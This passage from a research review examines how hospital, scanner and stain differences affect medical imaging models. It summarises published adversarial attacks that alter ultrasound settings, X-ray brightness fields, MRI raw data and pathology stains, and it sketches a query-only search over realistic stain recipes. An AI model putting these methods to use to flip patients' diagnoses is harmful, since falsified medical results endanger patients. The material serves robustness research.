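| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 72.7% | 93.2% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |

Of the ten models, only Virchow2 had an index above one, meaning that an image's nearest neighbours in the model's feature space shared its cancer more often than its centre. Logistic regression could still predict the centre from Virchow2's features nearly every time, so an index above one doesn't mean that the site information is gone.

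An index of one is also a less natural dividing line than it looks. In this dataset, two patches drawn at random have the same cancer 21% of the time and come from the same centre 21% of the time, so features with no information would score about one. Up to nine of a patch's 50 neighbours can come from its own slide, and these count towards both totals, which pulls every model's index towards one. Each cancer also comes from a different organ. Telling breast from liver is probably easier than telling a tumour from healthy tissue in the same organ, and the centre could have more influence on that harder task.

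Kömen and colleagues extended this work to tasks that include separating tumour from normal tissue. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the scores in that study ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, which can't be compared with de Jong's because the datasets differ. Phikon-v2 and Virchow2, the models at the extremes of de Jong's table, differed here too. The features of Phikon-v2 split first by hospital, while those of Virchow2 split first into tumour and normal and then by hospital.

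De Jong and colleagues also examined whether the centre influences errors. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours, so the patches that caused each mistake can be identified. Breast and colon cancer had data from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of the neighbours voting for the wrong cancer would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher for every model. With Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time. For example, when this model's features led to a breast cancer patch being classified as colon cancer, the cause was nearly always colon tissue from the same centre.

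The centre affected the vote because it strongly influenced which patches counted as similar. This was not a learned shortcut, because each centre had supplied equal numbers of breast and colon patches, so knowing the centre didn't help in choosing between the two. Most diagnostic models use a trained last layer instead of a vote, and that layer could learn to ignore the centre. To check this, de Jong and colleagues compared errors and found that logistic regression failed more often on the patches where the vote had failed because of the centre. This is weaker evidence, because a patch with little informative tissue would be hard for both methods.

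In one of Kömen and colleagues' examples, a classifier relied on a shortcut. It confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue.

### Does the diagnosis use the site?

The best evidence that a model can use the hospital to predict disease comes from an older study by Zech and colleagues. In their collection, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% from NIH. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on images pooled from both. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, where recognising the hospital doesn't help.

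Zech and colleagues then varied the link between hospital and disease directly. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals. The team trained a network on each set and tested it on other patients with the same split of cases, and on X-rays from Indiana.

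| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did on pooled images, whichever hospital had the higher rate of disease. This is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital to make their predictions. The lower scores at Indiana are less certain, because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

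Howard and colleagues divided pathology slides into training and test sets either at random or so that no hospital contributed to both. Across 58 clinical and genetic characteristics, keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average and by 0.291 in the worst case. The networks could predict 56 of the characteristics under the random division, but could no longer detect 20 of those when the hospitals were kept apart. Some shortcuts in the archive are obvious. For example, only two of the larger contributors had sent breast cancer slides mostly from patients whose disease progressed within three years, so recognising those hospitals helps predict prognosis. Some of the drop must have a different cause, because unfamiliar stains also reduce the performance of networks that have learned no shortcut.

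Other results show how loosely encoding and use are connected. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, pre-trained a network on unlabelled X-rays from NIH and CheXpert, a Stanford collection. They froze it, trained a pneumonia classifier on its features using NIH labels, and tested this on a third collection, RSNA, which they treat as an unseen hospital. In one version they also trained the features to defeat a second classifier that was learning to name the hospital. (Researchers call this adversarial training as well, but it involves no adversarial examples.)

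This cut the accuracy of the hospital probe from 98.9% to 85.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The pneumonia AUC on RSNA fell from 0.780 to 0.724, but results varied so much between runs that it may not have changed. On CheXpert it rose from 0.731 to 0.800, but that test contained only eight cases of pneumonia. The design may explain the lack of a clear gain, because the pneumonia classifier had seen labels only from NIH. It could not learn that one hospital has more disease than another, so the extra training had no such shortcut to remove.

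A model can encode the hospital strongly and still give consistent results on a particular task. Of the seven models that Ebbert and Della Corte tested, HistoEncoder, a model for prostate tissue, produced the output from which slides were most recognisable. It also graded tissue from unseen slides most accurately, at 59.7% against 47 to 52% for the others, though it received larger patches. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* directly tested changes of stain and scanner on soft tissue tumours and reports encouraging robustness for three foundation models, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. One of the three was Virchow, whose Robustness Index is below one. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) applied eleven simulated disturbances to twelve pathology foundation models and found them consistently more robust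 than older convolutional networks, with little further gain beyond mid-sized models.

### When the scanner changes

Guo and colleagues measured how the scanner's manufacturer affects a network's performance. They divided each of seven public collections in two by scanner make, trained a network on each part, and tested it on held-out patients from both parts. They repeated this ten times. In 11 of the 14 settings, the AUC was lower on the other make. The average change in AUC was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT.

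That ranking is uncertain. The X-ray results come from a single collection, and one result dominates the MRI average. A network trained on prostate scans from Siemens machines fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on other makes, which is no better than guessing. The drop was only 0.035 for a network trained on other makes and tested on Siemens scans. Without the Siemens result, the MRI average would be −0.034, closer to CT than to X-ray. Many of the changes are also smaller than the variation between runs. The low figure for CT is plausible, since CT has a fixed scale and more standardised acquisition, but two X-ray settings and four MRI settings are too few to rank X-ray against MRI.

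The losses are often larger in one direction than the other. In breast MRI, the performance of a network trained on GE scans fell by 0.072 on Siemens scans, while that of a network trained on Siemens scans rose by 0.005 on GE scans. If alterations that mimic scanner differences have similarly uneven effects, an attacker would need to know which machines supplied the target's training data. The experiment can't confirm this, because each make scanned different patients.

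Performance can drop even when the site stays the same. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 on one set of chest X-rays to 0.67 on another from the same institution. Conversely, some shortcuts work at more than one hospital, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) point out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays passed through the chest from the front or the back, in images from new hospitals. If these also correlate with COVID-19 there, a model that relies on them will pass an external test.

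### Changing the cue in a single image

DeGrave and colleagues came closest to an attack, although they were looking for shortcuts. They copied a common practice from early in the pandemic by taking all their COVID-positive X-rays from one source, a collection of 408 images mainly from scientific publications, and all their negative ones from NIH. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. Their networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Using simpler networks didn't help, and neither did counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 on their X-rays.

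DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the one typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The lungs stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that the networks used the marker. However, they report the shift in odds, not how many diagnoses changed. Even if the odds of disease triple from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, the patient still gets a negative result.

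Diagnoses flipped reliably when the researchers used generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The networks changed the markers and edges of the image, but they also changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease. A radiologist might have changed the diagnosis too, so the altered images don't count as adversarial examples.

The setting was also about as favourable to shortcuts as possible. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one shortcut. Their tests showed that sharpness and contrast could predict the COVID-19 label in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, is from the same source as the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset, which took its negative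 images from a different collection. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset also performed poorly on images from elsewhere. Combining two collections may have created a shortcut that neither contained alone, though the tests covered only sharpness and contrast.

A marker is easy to cut out and replace, but a stain or scanner signature runs through the whole image. Schoenpflug and colleagues note that evaluations in pathology rarely trace a change in performance to a specific, measurable property of the stain, so an attacker would have little guidance on what to alter. Kömen and colleagues' malignant patch shows that a hospital signature can accompany a dangerous error, but that signature was already in the patch. To test whether adding a signature could work as an attack, someone would have to take a malignant patch that the model classifies correctly, give it the signature of the hospital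 associated with healthy tissue without changing the cells, and check whether the model's answer changes. None of these studies did so, and changing the colour alone may not be enough, since the hospital remained recognisable after stain normalisation.

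## Attack experiments that alter the image as a scanner or laboratory would

An attacker who doesn't know which hospital-specific image features a model responds to can search the acquisition settings for those that change the diagnosis. Researchers have tried this, with varying strictness, on ultrasound, X-ray and MRI. Pathology researchers have most of the tools for such an attack, but have so far used them to test and train models.

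### Ultrasound settings and speckle

Ultrasound software turns recorded echoes into a picture. Echoes from deep tissue are weak because the tissue above absorbs sound, so the software amplifies them by an amount that depends on an assumed attenuation coefficient, $\beta$. It then compresses the echo strengths into 256 grey levels, showing everything below a lower threshold as black and everything above an upper threshold as white. In *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification*, Byra, Styczynski and colleagues (2020) attacked a diagnostic network by changing only $\beta$ and the two thresholds.

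They had the raw echoes of 33 patients from a Siemens machine and could therefore reconstruct the same scan as often as they liked. They started from $\beta = 0.9$ (in decibels per centimetre and megahertz) and thresholds of 10 and 55 decibels. The search could move $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1.3 and each threshold by up to 5 decibels either way. It treated the network as a black box and estimated the gradient by nudging each setting up and down:

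$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta} \approx \frac{L(\beta + \delta) - L(\beta - \delta)}{2\delta}$$

The attack then moved each setting one fixed step in the direction that raised the loss. With three settings, each round takes six queries, and ten rounds are enough to move any setting from its starting value to its limit, so an attack takes around sixty queries.

The network had diagnosed 27 of the 33 patients correctly, and the attack flipped 13 of those diagnoses, or 48%. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be between about 31% and 66%. The network had also been trained on the same 33 scans, reconstructed with the starting settings, and Byra and colleagues describe no separate test set. It may have fitted those settings unusually closely, which would make any change to them more damaging.

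They chose the starting thresholds by eye and limited the search ranges to keep the changes small, but they don't report having a doctor read the altered images. That is a serious gap for this disease. Fatty liver absorbs more sound than healthy liver, so darkening with depth is one of the signs doctors look for. Raising $\beta$ brightens the deep tissue and removes part of that sign. In the one example shown, the search had raised $\beta$ from 0.9 to 1.05, and the network no longer recognised the fatty liver. A doctor might also have been less sure of the diagnosis, in which case the altered image wouldn't count as an adversarial example.

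A more recent attack imitates ultrasound noise instead of changing the settings. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, targeted a network that outlines thyroid nodules. Ultrasound images have a grainy texture called speckle, caused by echoes interfering with one another. The attack generates random noise with the statistics of speckle, concentrates it around the outline the network has drawn, and multiplies the image by it. It tries up to 500 versions and keeps the most damaging one. Over 31 nodules, the average Dice score (the overlap between the predicted and the true outline, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.76 to 0.47. Losses for individual nodules ranged from 0.04 to 0.78. A second attack disturbed the middle range of spatial frequencies, where most of the tissue texture is, and lowered the average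 score to 0.65.

Structural similarity (SSIM), the paper's measure of realism, is 1 for identical images. It was 0.94 for the speckle attack and 0.82 for the frequency attack. But SSIM measures only how much the image has changed, and a scanner could produce a large change or be unable to produce a small one. The speckle attack also concentrates noise along the outline that a network has just drawn, whereas real speckle covers the whole image. The noise therefore has the texture of ultrasound speckle but not its spatial distribution, so the attack is only partly acquisition-constrained.

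### Uneven brightness in X-rays

X-ray images vary in brightness from one side to another because the radiation doesn't reach every part of the detector equally. Engineers call this smooth unevenness a bias field. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-Based X-Ray Recognition*, turned it into an attack. Their imaging model multiplies a clean image $X$ by a field $B$, pixel by pixel:

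$$X^a = X \cdot B$$

On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, $\log X + \log B$, so ordinary pixel attacks can optimise $\log B$ as they would any added perturbation. When Tian and colleagues did this, the field looked like noise. They then forced it to be smooth by writing $\log B$ as a polynomial in the pixel's coordinates, of degree ten at most. Such a polynomial has only a few dozen coefficients and varies gradually. To regain some local control, the attack may also bend the coordinate grid slightly at 16 by 16 control points. It maximises

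$$L(\log X + \log B(a, \theta),\, y) - \lambda_a \|a\|_1 - \lambda_\theta \|\theta - \theta_0\|_1$$

where $a$ stands for the coefficients, $\theta$ for the positions of the control points and $\theta_0$ for the unbent grid. The two penalties keep the field simple and the grid nearly straight.

The researchers fine-tuned three networks on a public collection of 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. Each network was about 88% accurate. They created the fields using full knowledge of one network, then tested them on the other two as well. For comparison, they ran five standard pixel attacks.

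| Field prepared on | Success on the same network | Success on the other two | Best pixel attack on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 38.7% | 7.6% and 14.1% | 1.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 34.5% | 7.8% and 6.0% | 2.5% |
| MobileNet | 33.5% | 20.1% and 19.0% | 0.7% |

Most of the pixel attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 10% of the brightness range, succeeded every time on the network they were prepared on. Restricting the attacker to smooth fields reduced the success rate by roughly two thirds. The fields that did work transferred better to the other two networks, probably because a broad change in brightness affects something that all three networks use, while pixel noise fits the details of one. However, the pixel attacks used a toolbox's default settings, and an attacker who tuned them for transfer might do better. All three networks were also trained on the same collection.

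There is little evidence that the brightness fields are realistic. Tian and colleagues used BRISQUE, an automatic score of image quality in which lower is better. The brightness fields scored between 28.6 and 29.5. One of the pixel attacks, BIM (an iterated form of FGSM), scored between 29.7 and 30.0, although the researchers describe the noise from the pixel attacks as obvious to the eye. Because the two sets of scores are so close, they don't prove that an X-ray machine could have produced the fields. The researchers didn't compare the fields with ones measured on real machines, and no radiologist checked that the pneumonia was still readable.

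In a side experiment, removing the polynomial's lowest-degree terms, a few at a time, cut the attack's success rate against ResNet50 from 38% to 19%. Those terms describe broad slopes and bowl-shaped variations in brightness, which are also what a misaligned beam would most plausibly produce. This suggests that much of the attack's strength came from its most realistic component. The study never tested those terms without the higher-degree ones. The obvious follow-up would be to do so and cap their size at what hospitals' machines show. The success rates were measured on three small networks from 2020 and don't carry over to current models.

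### Raw measurements in MRI

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail, and a Fourier transform turns these measurements, known as k-space, into an image. To shorten the scan, the scanner can record only a quarter or an eighth of the measurements, and a neural network fills in the rest. An attack on this network differs from the others because the network's output is the image the radiologist reads. A successful attack therefore misleads both the radiologist and any diagnostic model that uses the image. For this reason, the reader test has to be applied to the network's input instead of its output. Conventional reconstructions of the original and altered measurements should look the same, while the network's reconstructions differ.

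Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, attacked two such networks, a U-Net and the more elaborate E2E-VarNet, on knee scans from the public fastMRI collection. Their first attack adds noise $z$ to the measurements $k$:

$$\max_z \left\| S \odot \left( f(M(k + z)) - X \right) \right\|_2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|z_i\|_2 \le \eta \|k_i\|_2$$

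Here $M$ discards the frequencies that the fast scan skips, $f$ is the network, and $X$ is the image from the full measurement. The mask $S$ confines the attack to a region where radiologists had marked an injury. The limit applies to each receiver coil $i$ separately, and $\eta$ was at most 2.5%. Ten steps of PGD produced the noise.

The study reports no success rate. It measured the SSIM of the marked regions, which fell steadily as the noise grew, at about the same pace for both networks. A senior radiologist then helped to interpret examples. In one knee, the complete measurement showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament. With 2% noise and an eightfold faster scan, the U-Net's image showed a thickened ligament that could pass for an acute injury, and the E2E-VarNet's image showed one that could pass for an old tear. The same noise was barely visible when added to the complete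 measurement. In another knee, the attack made a ruptured ligament look more uniform, so a reader might miss the rupture. Attacking the whole picture instead of the marked region did much less damage there, which may explain why some earlier studies found diagnostic regions to be stable.

Morshuis and colleagues argue that their adversarial noise is realistic because it is about as strong as the thermal noise they measured in the background of the images. This shows only that its strength is realistic. Thermal noise is random, and across the many thousands of values in a scan it would almost never form the most harmful pattern, so this isn't an acquisition-constrained attack.

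The second attack changes only the angle at which the patient lies. The researchers simulated rotations of up to 5° in either direction in steps of 0.1°, for at most 101 attempts. They reconstructed each image, rotated it back and kept the angle that damaged the marked region most. The losses were smaller than with noise, but at −4.9° the U-Net blurred a sprained ligament enough that a reader might report a tear. The complete measurement hardly changed under the same rotation. Since a range of angles lowered the SSIM and patients don't lie perfectly straight, this could happen without an attacker. It is the most realistic of the MRI attacks, though it does less harm.

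Because of limited computing power, both networks were reduced versions. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, used pre-trained versions of the same two designs, on knees and brains, and tried to make them add a specific detail. They took the network's normal reconstruction $F(z)$, where $z$ now stands for the measurements, and drew a short white line in the middle to get a target image $y_t$. With a mask $m$ around the line, they looked for the $\delta$ that minimises

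$$\frac{\|m \odot (F(z+\delta) - y_t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1} + \frac{\|(1-m) \odot (F(z+\delta) - F(z))\|_2^2}{\|1-m\|_1}$$

The first term rewards the line, and the second rewards keeping everything else unchanged. The attack could change each value in k-space by at most one millionth.

When Buğday and colleagues turned the measurements into images without a network, the original and altered versions were practically identical, with an average SSIM of 1.00 after rounding. When a network did the reconstruction, the average SSIM ranged from 0.98 (E2E-VarNet, brains) down to 0.68 (U-Net, brains). Altered knee joints changed shape well beyond the line, and some brains showed folds that weren't there. Common image-quality measures didn't reveal which reconstructions had been tampered with, even when the team compared each one with a conventional reconstruction of the same scan.

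Small changes to the raw data can therefore cause large errors, but it is less clear how often the intended line appeared. The researchers judge the attack successful partly because the expression above nearly always ended up at around $10^{-8}$ or less. However, a change of at most one millionth amounted to about 1 to 2% of the input images, so typical image values are probably around one ten-thousandth, and their squares around $10^{-8}$. The expression could easily be this small even if the line had never appeared. No radiologist read the images, and the perturbation only resembles scanner noise, so the objection to Morshuis and colleagues' noise attack applies here too.

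### What a change of stain does to a pixel

For one dye and one colour channel, the staining formula for pathology slides reduces to

$$I = 255\, e^{-cv}$$

where $I$ is the brightness of the pixel, $c$ the amount of dye in it and $v$ how strongly the dye absorbs that colour. Take $v = 0.65$. A pixel with $c = 1.0$ has a brightness of $255\,e^{-0.65}$, about 133. If the laboratory stains 20% more heavily, $c$ becomes 1.2 and the brightness $255\,e^{-0.78}$, about 117. The pixel is 16 levels darker, eight times as much as a budget of 2/255 allows. To stay within that budget, the laboratory would have to keep the amount of dye constant to within about 2.3%.

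The change also isn't uniform. Bare glass has no dye and stays at 255, while a pixel with $c = 1.4$ darkens the most, by 17 levels. Heavier staining therefore darkens the tissue but not the gaps between cells, whereas lowering the image's brightness would darken both.

Stain intensity varies by more than 2.3% in every laboratory, and a change of 20% is ordinary. Schoenpflug and colleagues measured stain intensity, defined as the level that only the darkest 5% of pixels exceed, on slides from 738 patients with bowel cancer. It ranged from 0.57 to 3.10 for haematoxylin, a factor of more than five, and from 0.46 to 2.20 for eosin. Part of this variation comes from the tissue, since a tumour packed with nuclei takes up more haematoxylin. But in the collection of neighbouring slices stained with different recipes, where the tissue is nearly the same, typical haematoxylin intensity was still 1.58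 for one group of recipes and 2.10 for another.

The usual tests don't properly cover such a change in stain. Raising the pixel budget to 16 levels would allow it, but would also allow any other pattern of that strength, including some that might alter the edge of a nucleus. Tests on slides from a new hospital include large changes in stain, but they cover only the stain those slides have, which may not be the worst realistic one for a particular patient.

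Schoenpflug and colleagues tested 306 models on the same slides in their original stain and with four large simulated changes: weak stain, strong stain, the two dyes more alike in colour, and the two dyes more distinct. The models had to recognise microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers that affects the choice of treatment. A model's best and worst AUC differed by 0.007 to 0.079. The largest single loss was 7.8 percentage points, when the two dyes were more alike, but the median change was below 0.6 points for every stain. Models built on Virchow2, which had the best Robustness Index in de Jong and colleagues' comparison, were less stable than those built on two other foundation models.

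These AUC figures don't measure whether an attacker could change a patient's diagnosis, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a heavy stain raised every patient's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but patients just below the threshold would get a different diagnosis. Schoenpflug and colleagues leave the stability of the scores themselves to future work.

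### Recolouring one breast-cancer dataset as another

Springenberg, Frommholz and colleagues (2022) came closer to simulating a change of hospital in *From Modern CNNs to Vision Transformers*. They used two public datasets of breast tissue images, BreaKHis and IDC, and trained a pair of generative networks (a CycleGAN) to recolour images from each dataset to resemble the other. The networks learned from unmatched images and were designed to change colour but not shape. The team also trained eleven types of classifier on one dataset to distinguish cancer from benign tissue, then tested each on new images from that dataset, on the same images recoloured, and on images from the other dataset. The AUCs for three of the eleven were as follows.

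| Classifier | Trained on | Own images | Own images, recoloured | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | IDC | 0.955 | 0.925 | 0.651 |
| Inception V3 | IDC | 0.948 | 0.900 | 0.709 |
| ViT-T | IDC | 0.946 | 0.925 | 0.574 |
| ConvNeXt-L | BreaKHis | 0.965 | 0.874 | 0.668 |
| Inception V3 | BreaKHis | 0.986 | 0.887 | 0.751 |
| ViT-T | BreaKHis | 0.975 | 0.792 | 0.593 |

Across all eleven, recolouring lowered the AUC by 1.8 to 5.7% for classifiers trained on IDC and by 9.5 to 18.8% for those trained on BreaKHis. BreaKHis is much smaller than IDC, so its classifiers may have learned to depend more on colour, though the two generators also differed in how well they matched their target.

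All the classifiers were trained with random hue shifts across the whole colour spectrum, and shifting the hue of an entire test image had little effect on them. The CycleGAN still reduced their performance, which a test using only whole-image hue shifts would have missed. The CycleGAN recolours different parts of the tissue differently, as a real stain does, and training on whole-image shifts evidently didn't make the classifiers robust to that.

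The generators in this experiment were trained only to imitate the other dataset's colours, without access to the classifiers' output. The losses in performance therefore show the average effect of colour changes that were not chosen to fool the classifiers. An attacker could at least generate several recoloured versions of each image and submit one that the classifier gets wrong. The team could have tested this with the five CycleGANs they trained for each direction, but they report averages.

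They also caution that the recolouring might not preserve the staining that marks cancerous regions. If a generator makes nuclei paler, it weakens a sign that pathologists use, and some of the lost AUC would then reflect damage to the image rather than a weakness in the classifier. No pathologist checked whether this happened. Colour accounted for the smaller part of the difference between the datasets, since the classifiers did far worse on real images from the other dataset than on recoloured ones. Recolouring those real images to match the training data helped most of the classifiers trained on IDC a little, but made the ones trained on BreaKHis worse.

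### Keeping the texture measurements the same

All these attacks limit how the attacker may change the image. Another approach allows any change as long as the result has the same measurable properties as a real scan. Radiomic features are standardised measurements of brightness and texture computed from medical images. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) introduced a distance that compares the statistics of these features between sets of images. This distance grows when images come from an unfamiliar source, are corrupted or have been attacked.

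Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging*, asked whether adversarial examples are still possible when the Fréchet radiomic distance is limited. They altered the strengths of an image's spatial frequencies, looking for changes that would mislead the model as much as possible while keeping this distance small. They searched with a particle swarm, a gradient-free method in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far.

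Across several medical imaging models, perturbations that kept the distance at or below 0.05 consistently failed to change the model's output meaningfully. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that radiomic realism intrinsically limits adversarial attacks.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. A particle swarm searches poorly over thousands of frequencies, so an attacker with gradients might find adversarial examples that it missed. A white-box attack under the same limit would be a much stricter test.

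Even if the limit holds, it would not protect against a change of site. It keeps the altered image close to the original's texture, whereas another hospital's scanner would change that texture. Even a different CT kernel changes lung texture, and the radiomic distance is meant to detect differences between sources. An image that looked exactly like a genuine scan from another hospital could therefore exceed 0.05 and count as unrealistic. To test attacks that imitate another hospital's image acquisition, researchers would have to measure the distance to real images from that hospital.

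### Towards the appearance of a real hospital

A limited search of preprints on staining attacks found no experiment that made an image look more like those from a particular real hospital to change the model's diagnosis, though one may exist elsewhere. Attacks in pathology more often add a pattern of pixels that no stain would produce. For example, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single fixed pattern that, when added to input images, lowers the accuracy of classifiers built on seven foundation models.

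The nearest thing is the inner step of a training method. Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, uses PGD to find the stain that raises a network's loss most:

$$\max_{\|\delta_W\| \le \tau_W,\ \|\delta_h\| \le \tau_H} L\left( f_\theta\left( I_0\, e^{-(W + \delta_W)(h \odot (1 + \delta_h))} \right),\, y \right)$$

This is the one-dye formula extended to two dyes and three colour channels. $W$ holds the colours of the dyes, $h$ holds their amounts in each pixel, and $I_0$ is the brightness of the light source. The limits come from measurements on 1,000 training images from three hospitals. Each dye's colour can turn by up to 20.2° in colour space, and its amount can change by up to 98.7%.

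Hong reports how accurate the network becomes when trained on the resulting images, but not how often such a stain changes the diagnosis of a network trained in the ordinary way. The limit on the amount of dye is also far too loose for an attack that must leave the disease readable. A 98.7% reduction would raise the pixel in the earlier example from 133 to 253, almost the brightness of bare glass, and a pathologist couldn't diagnose anything from such a slide.

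An attack restricted to realistic stains would not need gradients. Schoenpflug and colleagues published a stain library covering 11 realistic staining recipes on seven scanners, or 77 combinations. Anyone who can query a model could recolour a slide with each combination in turn and stop when the diagnosis changes. To imitate a particular hospital, the attacker would instead measure the stain on a few of its slides. Recolouring would not reproduce the scanner's sharpness and texture.

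The missing step is to run this search on slides that a model diagnoses correctly, count the patients whose diagnosis changes under at least one real stain, and have a pathologist confirm that the altered slides still show the original disease. Published averages can't provide this count because they don't show whether different stains affect the same patients. Suppose each of ten stains changes the diagnosis of 2% of patients. An attacker who picks the best stain for each patient succeeds with 2% of patients if every stain affects the same ones, and with 20% if each stain affects different ones. The model's average accuracy under each stain is the same in both cases.

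## Attack experiments in which attacker and target have data from different sites

An attacker who relies on transfer needs images to train the surrogate, but an outsider rarely has the target hospital's images. Most experiments nevertheless train the surrogate and target models on the same images. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues found in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) that all the earlier medical studies of black-box attacks they knew of had done this. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) describes the same practice in machine learning generally.

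### Different patients from the same collection

Bortsova and colleagues ran the main controlled test of what happens when the data differ. They used three public collections:

- 88,702 photographs of the retina, in which a network had to find diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral
- 112,120 chest X-rays labelled with 14 findings
- 327,680 small patches of lymph node, some of them with metastatic cancer

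After setting test images aside, they randomly divided the patients in each collection into two halves. The target trained on the first half. The surrogate trained on the same half, the other half, or 50% of the other half. Each network used one of two standard designs, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121, and started from random weights.

The researchers altered the test images with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD, and averaged the results. Each pixel could change by up to 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5 grey levels out of 256. They chose this limit by eye as the largest that still looked subtle, although the changes were already visible on the X-rays. Shuffling the same pixel changes randomly had almost no effect on the target model, so the damage came from their pattern rather than the amount of noise.

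The table gives the target's AUC on the altered images. A lower value means a more successful attack.

| Surrogate's design | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as target | Same half | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same as target | Other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same as target | 50% of other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
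| Different | Same half | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | 50% of other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The AUC can drop below 0.5 because the attack lowers the network's disease scores for diseased images and raises them for healthy ones, so healthy images tend to score higher. At an AUC of zero, every healthy image would score higher than every diseased one.

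When the surrogate and target had the same design, training the surrogate on other patients raised the target's AUC under attack by 0.12 for retinal images, 0.08 for X-rays and 0.26 for lymph node images. When the designs differed, the gains were 0.11, 0.01 and 0.03. For X-rays and lymph nodes, the different design alone removed more than half of the attack's effect, leaving less for the different data to remove. For retinal images, halving the surrogate's training set protected the target more than changing the patients did. An attacker with images from one small hospital could therefore have a weaker attack too.

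The researchers split each collection at random, so any clinic or scanner that supplied many patients had patients in both halves. The experiment therefore measured the effect of different patients while the mix of sites stayed about the same.

Transfer would probably weaken further if the two networks were trained on data from different sites, because they could learn different site cues. The attacker would also have to compute gradients on an image from the target's hospital, using a surrogate trained without images from that hospital. In the experiment, the test images resembled the training images of both networks.

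A better attack might recover some of the lost transfer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) tested networks that outline organs in 3D scans and found that iterative attacks on pixels tend to overfit to the surrogate. Single-step FGSM transferred better, and attacks on an image's spatial frequencies combined strong effects on the surrogate with good transfer. Bortsova and colleagues also found that FGSM transferred better than PGD on retinal images. In their comparison of budgets, FGSM lowered the target's AUC to 0.44, while PGD lowered it to 0.56. They didn't try frequency attacks, so their figures may overstate how much protection different data would give against a skilled attacker.

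### The same starting weights

Labelled medical images are scarce, so developers often start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and continue training it on medical images. Two hospitals that do this begin with similar networks even if they never exchange an image. Bortsova and colleagues tested whether this similarity helps an attacker, training the attacker's and target's networks on the same half of the patients.

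| Designs | Target's start | Surrogate's start | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
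| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

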